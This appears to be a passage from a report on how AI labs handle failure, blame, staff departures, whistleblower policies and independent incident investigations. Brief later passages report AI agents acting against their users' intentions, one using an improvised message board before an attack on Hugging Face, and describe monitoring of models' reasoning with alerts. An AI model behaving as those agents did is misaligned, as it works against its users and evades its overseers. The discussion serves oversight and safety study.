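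Who stays can matter more than how many stay. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on strikes at two aircraft manufacturers, one of them Lockheed. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes but soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had kept working, often in place of the strikers, and the researchers thought companies lose less knowledge when managers know how production works. At the university, courses that got a new coordinator took much longer to settle down. A lab that demotes the head of a failed project might therefore lose a lot of knowledge even if the rest of the team stays.

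Across companies, turnover seems to do much less damage. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* pooled 48 samples and found an average correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance, although the link was stronger in some settings. *Collective turnover* also found a negative relationship and reported that turnover among managers made it stronger. These results suggest that most companies can replace most people. They are less reassuring about rare dangers, because a company that has lost the only people who understood a weakness may perform well until that weakness causes an accident.

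### What the remaining staff learn

The forgetting model also includes new learning, which may slow after job cuts. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, surveyed employees of a large American electronics company before, during and after it cut about 15% of its workforce. On a four-point scale, the average rating of how creative their work was fell from 2.73 before the cuts to 2.35 when the cuts were about 60% complete. Five months after the cuts ended, it had risen only to 2.54, although ratings of productivity had almost recovered.

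The company's records are consistent with this. Employees reported 24% fewer inventions to the company while the workforce shrank by 15%, a drop of about 11% per person. Patent applications fell roughly in line with the workforce, but they take longer to prepare, so any effect on them would appear later.

Employees rated creativity lower when they expected more cuts in their department or had lost many of the colleagues they worked with. Past cuts in their own department mattered less. One employee said people "don't take risks because of the ramifications", and another said communication was no longer as "open and honest". If AI researchers react similarly, repeated reorganisations like Meta's could reduce how much a lab learns even when nobody loses a job.

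The cuts may not explain the whole decline. The company's main market was changing radically at the time, each survey reached different people, and fewer than half of those invited replied. The three measures of downsizing together accounted for only about 4% of the differences in people's ratings of creativity. The company made the cuts because of disappointing profits, not to punish anyone for a failed project, so the study is better evidence about the effects of instability than of blame.

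How quickly leaders end a failed project can also affect what people learn from it. *How Does Project Termination Impact Project Team Members?* (Shepherd, Patzelt and colleagues, 2014) studied research and development subsidiaries of a large multinational. Staff disliked slow cancellations, which they experienced as a "creeping death" that kept them from new opportunities. But because the company reassigned people soon after a project ended, a slow cancellation gave them time to think about what had gone wrong and write it down. An AI lab that cancels a training run and reassigns everyone within days may be treating its staff well but losing what they could have learned from the failure.

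In *Moving forward from project failure*, an earlier survey first published in 2011, Shepherd, Patzelt and Wolfe found that people were less upset by a failed project if they thought their organisation treated failure as normal. The 257 respondents were scientists in Germany, according to Fradera's *Too much focus on 'learning from failure' can make us unhappy* (2012). Those who kept going over the failure said they learned more, but they became more distressed over time. Those who alternated between thinking about it and putting it out of their minds also learned more, and their distress faded.

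More distressed people were less committed to the organisation, so blaming people for a failure could drive away some whom leaders had hoped to keep. But in the 2014 study, Shepherd and colleagues found that negative feelings motivated people to make sense of what had gone wrong, so a lab where nobody minded failing might learn little from its failures. Both studies relied on people's own accounts of what they had learned, which can be wrong even when people are confident in them.

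### When departures help

Some knowledge is worth losing. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that companies need to discard some of what they know. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of Lockheed's experience carried over when it introduced a shorter version of the L-1011. Lessons from one AI model will presumably also apply only in part to the next. A researcher who remembers that a safeguard failed on an old model may discourage colleagues from trying it on a new one where it would work.

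Newcomers may also see dangers that longer-serving colleagues have stopped noticing. Someone who joined NASA a year before the Challenger launch would not have spent years getting used to damaged seals, and might have asked why the seals were burning at all.

A departure can expose a hidden failure, because someone who inherits a weak safety test can report the weakness at little personal risk and may get credit for fixing it. But the successor has to find the weakness first, and the person who could have pointed it out has left. A new team will soon become suspicious of a test that every model passes, but will find it much harder to discover that the old team dropped the most difficult questions because they took too long to grade.

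### What people say when they leave

People who leave a lab can also report risks from outside. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, publicly explained his resignation in May 2024, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

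Leike put his name to the statement and had dealt with the leaders directly, so it is good evidence of a real and serious disagreement. He had presumably told the leaders most of this before he resigned, so the statement is poor evidence that they were uninformed. According to Obsolete, Fortune also reported that Superalignment never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. That claim is more useful to outsiders than a general complaint about culture, because anyone with access to OpenAI's records could check it.

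David Robinson left OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the company's safety reports, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), so he may have known which caveats were left out of the published versions. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticized the company more broadly, calling its culture "broken" and arguing that labs need safety standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants, according to 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). He also wrote that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

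An insider's view of a company's culture deserves some weight, but two honest employees could see the same events and disagree about whether the culture was broken. Jacob Coxon gave up equity by resigning early from Anthropic, which is a good reason to think Coxon's concerns were sincere. That doesn't make them correct, and colleagues with the same information chose to stay.

Former employees' knowledge of a lab also goes out of date. They cannot see whether leaders fixed a problem after they left, and the agreements some of them signed may limit what they can reveal. But leaving may have made it easier for Miles Brundage to speak. He resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI in October 2024 and gave constraints on publishing as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete.

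Some former employees take their knowledge to another lab. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. People who change employers might help their new colleagues avoid an old mistake, but confidentiality may prevent them from describing it. In the pizza study, knowledge spread only between shops with the same owner. The lab an employee left may repeat a failure even if people elsewhere in the industry remember it.

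Current employees who speak anonymously have more recent information. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

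With that many sources, the story is unlikely to rest on one person's grudge. But it can't show how common these views are, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist, and some of the sources worked outside the two companies. Readers also can't test claims about models that only insiders can use. The sources' anonymity is weak evidence of fear, since staff who are comfortable raising concerns with their managers may still be breaking company rules by talking to the press.

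The story is also unclear about what executives knew. The sources described debates already under way inside the companies, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "the hardest safety work is still ahead", so the general worry had evidently reached the leadership. Employees who call executives out of touch may mean that the executives have not seen the worst test results, or that they have seen them and drawn a different conclusion. Only the first would support the claim that bad news is not reaching leaders. An outsider would need to know which results the executives had received, and when, to distinguish between the two.

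## Holding people to account without punishing reports

Leaders can penalise careless work without teaching everyone else to hide failures, but only if staff know in advance which conduct will be punished. Aviation regulators have tried to do this since the 1970s by offering people immunity from some penalties when they promptly report an honest mistake. Staff at AI labs have narrower protection. Under company policies and whistleblower laws, managers cannot punish someone for reporting a danger, but they can still demote that person because their project failed.

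### Error, risky habit and recklessness

The psychologist James Reason made the idea of a just culture well known in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Reason thought that people will not report mistakes to an employer who punishes all of them, and will not respect one who excuses everything. In the version that David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed for airlines and hospitals, leaders sort conduct into three classes:

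| Conduct | What the person did | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Meant to do the right thing and slipped | Support the person and fix whatever made the slip easy |
| Risky habit | Took a shortcut without seeing the danger, or thinking it was justified | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | Knew the danger was serious and had no good reason to accept it | Impose a penalty |

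The response depends on what the person chose to do, not on how much damage followed. An engineer whose slip destroys a month of work gets help, while one who recklessly turns off a safeguard gets a penalty even if nothing goes wrong. Leaders may find this hard to apply after an expensive failure. Baron and Hershey found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rated the same decision worse when they learned it had turned out badly.

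To decide whether someone deserves blame, Reason recommends asking whether a competent colleague with the same training might have done the same thing in that situation, knowing only what the person knew then. If so, punishing the person achieves little, because a replacement would probably do the same.

Suppose a researcher facing a launch deadline misses a required safety check. If the researcher forgot it, that is an error. If the researcher skipped it deliberately, and four of their six colleagues admit to doing the same whenever they are behind, it is a risky habit, and the manager who set the deadlines is at least as responsible. But if the colleagues would never skip the check, and the researcher knew that nothing else would catch a dangerous fault, skipping it was reckless. Leaders therefore have to talk to the colleagues before deciding which case it is, and the colleagues will be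 honest only if they don't expect to be punished for what they admit.

A second researcher finds that a safety filter fails a test and leaves the result out of the report. A just culture does not protect concealment, so a penalty is reasonable if leaders can show that the researcher hid the result deliberately. Holding a surprising result for two days to rerun the test is good practice, but rerunning the test until the filter passes and reporting only the pass is concealment. The answer to Reason's question may be that competent colleagues would have hidden the result too. A penalty may still be fair in that case, but leaders then have a much bigger problem, because other researchers may also be hiding results.

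Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where they draw it. If the executive whose launch was delayed also decides whether the researcher was reckless, staff have good reason to doubt the verdict. They would be more likely to trust a panel that included other researchers, though those researchers might be lenient with a friend.

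The three classes also fit research less well than flying, because a pilot usually has a procedure to follow and nobody has written one for choosing a new training method. Most failed experiments involve no misconduct, so a just culture gives no grounds for demoting someone merely because a sensible experiment failed. But it doesn't tell leaders whom to put in charge of the next project. Reason's question can still help them decide, if they ask whether other good researchers would have tried the same experiment after seeing the same small-scale results.

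### Immunity for pilots and air traffic controllers

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing its findings.

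The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if the violation was accidental and the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, cases that show a pilot is not competent to fly, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Even when the immunity applies, the FAA can still put the violation on record.

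Pilots therefore have a reason to report even a mistake that nobody else noticed, because the report can spare them a penalty if the mistake is discovered later. In terms of the reporting rule, the FAA has made the penalty for reporting much lower than the penalty for being caught. The conditions also show that immunity can exclude people who are dangerous or who keep making the same mistake.

The FAA's promise doesn't bind the airline, which could still fire the pilot. Many American airlines therefore run their own schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which the company, the FAA and usually the pilots' union review reports together. The company agrees not to discipline people for mistakes described in reports the group accepts. An AI lab would need a scheme more like these than like NASA's, because the penalties its researchers fear come mainly from their employer.

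Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that gave air traffic controllers immunity if they reported an incident within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, alcohol or drugs. The law also made reports confidential, made it an offence to leak them, and allowed penalties for failing to report. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an industry group called the Global Aviation Information Network, Denmark's air traffic service received about 980 reports in the scheme's first year, up from about 15 the year before.

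Danish airspace can't have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so most of the extra reports must describe kinds of incident that controllers hadn't reported before. This is some of the best evidence that people report more when they are safe from punishment. But the law introduced immunity, confidentiality and mandatory reporting together, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. A lab that copied only the immunity might see a much smaller rise.

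More reports do not necessarily make anyone safer either. Some of the 980 were presumably trivial, and staff can miss a serious report among trivial ones. A safety office with time to study 200 reports a year could study all 15 under the old system but would leave 780 unexamined under the new one. To show that the scheme improved safety, researchers would need an independent measure, such as how often radar records show two aircraft too close together. NASA likewise warns against using its voluntary reports to estimate how common a problem is.

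Confidentiality would also be harder to provide at an AI lab. A report from one of thousands of pilots is difficult to trace once names are removed, but if six people built a safety filter, their colleagues can guess who reported its failure.

### Reviews that assign no personal blame

An AI lab could more easily adopt the "blameless postmortem" used at software companies, because many of its staff already know it. After a serious failure, engineers write an account of what happened that treats people's mistakes as something to explain, not to punish. John Allspaw's *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) describes how this worked at Etsy, an online marketplace. The engineers involved explained, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected to happen and what they had assumed.

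Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends deciding in advance which events require a review, such as data loss or a failure that monitoring missed. That way, nobody has to accuse a colleague to start a review. The engineers then record the timeline, effects, causes and a list of repairs, each assigned to an owner, and senior engineers check the document.

An accident at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, shows what such a review can find. In January 2017 an engineer fixing a fault late at night deleted the main database by running a command on the wrong machine, and GitLab lost about six hours of data. Its public account did not name the engineer, and much of it dealt with the backups. One of the backup programs had been failing because it was the wrong version, and the emails warning of this had never arrived, problems that firing the engineer would not have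 fixed.

An AI lab could review a failed safeguard in the same way, by asking why the short test seemed sufficient and what information would have led the team to run a longer one. The review would also produce the written record that is otherwise missing when a team leaves.

Most of the evidence for blameless reviews comes from companies that use and like them, which is weaker than a comparison with companies that don't. Blameless reviews also don't stop a manager from learning who made a mistake and remembering it when deciding on promotions. Engineers know this, so leaving names out of a review will not produce much candour if the next performance ratings reflect what people admitted in it.

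### The case for sanctions

Leaders who never penalise anyone also create risks. People who do every check will resent a colleague who skips checks and gets the same bonus, and they may eventually stop doing the checks themselves. When a careless person can harm the public, saying that the company has learned from the experience is not enough.

Research on psychological safety gives this view some support. In *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023), Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli found that people did routine tasks better as psychological safety rose, up to a point, but did them worse when it was very high. The decline was smaller where people felt collectively accountable for results.

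This finding is relevant to AI labs because much of their safety work is repetitive, including scheduled tests, log reviews and checks before a software change, even though frontier research is far from routine. A lab could reasonably give the researchers who invent new safeguards a lot of freedom while being strict about whether people complete the checks. However, the study measured performance and did not test whether sanctions would lead people to conceal their mistakes. It is evidence for accountability, but it gives little support to the kind of punishment that Llama 4's leaders received.

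Leaders can also use sanctions against concealment, as Denmark did by penalising failure to report. A lab might promise that it will not fire anyone because a filter failed, but will fire anyone who knowingly leaves the failure out of a safety report. Careful staff would have no reason to object, and the threat would encourage honesty.

As the reporting rule implies, punishing concealment works less well for failures that leaders are unlikely to discover. A lab can't make up for the low chance of discovery with ever harsher penalties, because it can't do much worse to an employee than fire them. It also has to make sure that people who report failures suffer little for it. Investigators may struggle to prove what someone knew, and people can protect themselves by not looking. For example, a tester who suspects that a test is too easy can avoid checking, and then has no finding to conceal.

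People who have already hidden something also need a chance to correct it. Someone who has hidden a bad result for a month will probably keep hiding it if confessing means dismissal. A lab could reserve its harshest penalties for people who stay silent until asked, and treat those who come forward earlier more leniently. Some people would wait longer to report because of this leniency, but the lab would hear about problems it might otherwise never find.

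### What the labs promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It prohibits retaliation against people who raise a concern in good faith. Its definition of retaliation extends beyond dismissal to demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation. Staff can go to their manager or the compliance team, or use an anonymous line introduced in April 2024. They can also go to a government agency without telling OpenAI. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

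OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. For misconduct, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. It may also conclude that the company has already made a business decision with the appropriate people involved. OpenAI notes that this safety review is not a formal investigation.

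The difference makes sense because experts can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and no investigator can settle that by interviewing them. But the process would not necessarily have helped the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face. The compliance team could have found that the executives knew about the concern and had decided to keep to the schedule.

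The AI Whistleblower Initiative's early assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's and found that OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of the group's 13 earlier recommendations. It also found no appeal route, no measures of how well the system works, and no binding language that would make the promises enforceable beyond existing law. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so an employee who relied on the policy alone might have no case in court.

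AIWI warns insiders that reporting internally may increase their risk, citing research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal law. That figure alone can't support the warning. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, we would expect internal whistleblowers to make up about 95% of the cases even if reporting internally were no more dangerous than going to a regulator.

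Other labs have published less. In December 2025 Anthropic released a whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial for that reason. The whistleblowing policy would not protect a researcher who thought Anthropic was following its scaling policy but considered the scaling policy too weak. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI.

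The *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave average scores of 4.9 to Google, 4.8 to OpenAI, 4.7 to Anthropic, 2.2 to Meta and 1.0 to xAI, with individual items scoring up to 10. Labs with similar averages had different strengths. Anthropic scored 10 for the range of people it protected and 0 for making its policy accessible, while OpenAI scored 3 and 10. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) explains that Anthropic had no public policy at the time but had described its internal one in a survey. The scores predate the newer OpenAI and Anthropic policies, and they measure the rules, not whether managers follow them.

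OpenAI's rules for responding to dangerous behaviour by its models may do more to get bad news reported than its policy on raising concerns. After the July attack, OpenAI paired its monitoring of models' written reasoning with automatic alerts to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

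Raising a warning takes less courage under these rules. After a severe alert, the person who wants to continue an important test now has to justify that choice, whereas previously the person who wanted to stop it did. An engineer who pauses a run can also point to the rule if a colleague complains. But the 30-minute rule applies only when software raises an alarm, so it does not help an evaluator who suspects that a passed test was too easy. In its account, OpenAI also does not say how managers will treat someone whose pauses repeatedly prove unnecessary.

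### The exit agreements

OpenAI's earlier treatment of departing staff gave people reason to distrust its promises. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He had already earned this equity, so staff who refused to sign risked losing pay for past work, not just a bonus for leaving quietly.

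After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from the clause, and Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* also mentions a request for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate. Altman's statement may be true, but a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out, and those who signed couldn't have known the company would relent.

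In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The agreements are poor evidence that employees withheld results from OpenAI's own leaders, because they affected what people could say after leaving. They do suggest that the public can't take a former employee's silence to mean there is nothing to report.

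### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for this problem. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. A danger is catastrophic if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their officers and directors every quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not include the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though OpenAI may provide them anyway.

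*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group SB 53 protects. The law covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator would clearly qualify, but an engineer who happens to find a danger while fixing a training run might not. OpenAI opens its own anonymous channel to everyone, which AIWI took as a sign that the company interprets the law broadly. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct.

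The high threshold is a problem for early warnings. In May 2026 OpenAI's staff saw an agent using an improvised message board. Someone who reported it to the state would have needed reasonable cause to think that this odd behaviour could lead to a catastrophe. But most of its significance became clear only in July. The law helps most when the evidence is already alarming, when colleagues are less likely to ignore it.

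The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and those who help someone to report, as OpenAI acknowledges in the European appendix to its policy. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when they reported a breach and the authorities took no appropriate action in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. If an employer penalises an employee who made a report, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. However, it only protects reports of breaches of EU law, which leaves out some dangers, and most frontier researchers work in the United States or Britain.

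Congress had not passed a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers by the summer of 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chair of the committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote.

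A draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. In July, six members of the House introduced a bill developed from that draft, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

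Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger is far below California's threshold and nobody has broken a law. The employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the penalty. If they won, they could get their job back and double their lost pay.

The bill's details could still leave researchers exposed, as *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains. The bill refers to an employer's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The executives who answered the two OpenAI employees' emails might claim they had responded. The bill also does not mention equity. Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $300,000 and loses $2 million in unvested shares. Double pay for a year would bring them $600,000, and a court's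 reading of the law would determine whether they could recover the shares.

Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill leaves out employees of outside organisations that test a lab's models without a paid contract. These employees may be the first to notice that a lab has published only the favourable results.

It can be hard to prove why someone lost a job, whichever law applies. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

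Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation if an employer penalises someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can prove otherwise. In a case like this, the company would have to produce its evidence. The drawback is that an employee who expects to be fired for a good reason could file a report first, though an honest company with decent records should usually be able to rebut the presumption. Koch leads AIWI and helped write both of these analyses, so they are not independent support for AIWI's criticisms of the labs. All three come from people who want stronger protection.

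### Protection for the report but not for the failure

These rules do little for someone whose project failed. Suppose a researcher spends a year building a filter, discovers that it doesn't work and tells the head of safety. Six months later, the head of safety gives the next filter to somebody else and moves the researcher to a minor project. This is retaliation if the report was the reason. But if the reason was the failed filter, it is an ordinary staffing decision, and the researcher has no grounds for complaint under the policy or the law.

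OpenAI's definition of retaliation explicitly excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some such exception, because otherwise an employee could avoid every poor rating by raising a concern beforehand. But the researcher knows that the report revealed the failure. It makes little difference to them whether the head of safety objects to the report or to the failure it describes, since keeping quiet would have avoided either objection.

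The researcher with the broken filter has at least reported a danger, but someone who admits that a training method does not work has usually reported neither a danger nor a crime, so whistleblower law does not protect them.

Aviation handles this better because its immunity covers the mistake itself. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude escapes the usual penalty for the error. A lab could similarly promise that if researchers promptly report their own honest failures, managers will not count those failures against them in that year's performance rating, pay or choice of project. A panel outside the researcher's reporting line could decide which cases qualify.

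This promise would have drawbacks. Managers learn about people's judgement partly from their failures, and a lab that ignored every failure would put some important projects in the wrong hands. A compromise, based on the FAA's limits, would be to exclude recklessness and people who have recently broken the rules. Managers would still remember the failures, so the promise would probably work better for ratings and bonuses, which leave records that a panel can check, than for the informal choice of whom to trust with the next big model.

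### Independent investigations

An outside investigation could show whether staff stayed silent and why. Aviation has long separated such investigations from punishment. Under international rules, investigators examine accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit over a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence. Regulators and prosecutors can still act against someone, but they have to make their own case.

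METR has proposed something similar for AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* describes a plan in which labs would log misbehaviour by AI agents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The investigators would want to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff.

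The interviews matter most for finding out how people pass on bad news. Logs can show that an agent used a message board in May, but not whether the person who noticed it told a manager, or what the manager replied. But METR mainly wants to answer questions about the models, such as what motivated an agent and which part of its training was responsible. An investigation could answer all of these and still not explain why nobody stopped the run.

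After the July attack, METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour, while OpenAI is reviewing its own processes for detecting and responding to such incidents. OpenAI knows its systems best and has promised to improve them, but it is also judging its own managers.

Outside investigators would get better answers only if staff trusted them. They would need to keep interviews confidential, and the lab would have to agree to keep what people said out of performance reviews. Staff would also need clear rules about what they may tell an investigator. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contacts with outside organisations may have made people more careful about talking to outsiders, whatever the merits of the decision.

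METR can't compel anyone to talk, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas. METR also depends on labs for access to their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its public criticism of Anthropic's report suggests that this hasn't stopped it from speaking out. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and by then the lab may be training a new model, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

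Incident investigations also miss failures that have not yet caused an incident. To find them, an auditor could pick 50 completed safety tests at random and compare the raw results with what reached the lab's leaders. If the reports consistently left out the worst results, the lab would have direct evidence of selective reporting. The auditor could then interview the people involved without waiting for an incident. No frontier lab seems to have published the results of such an audit.
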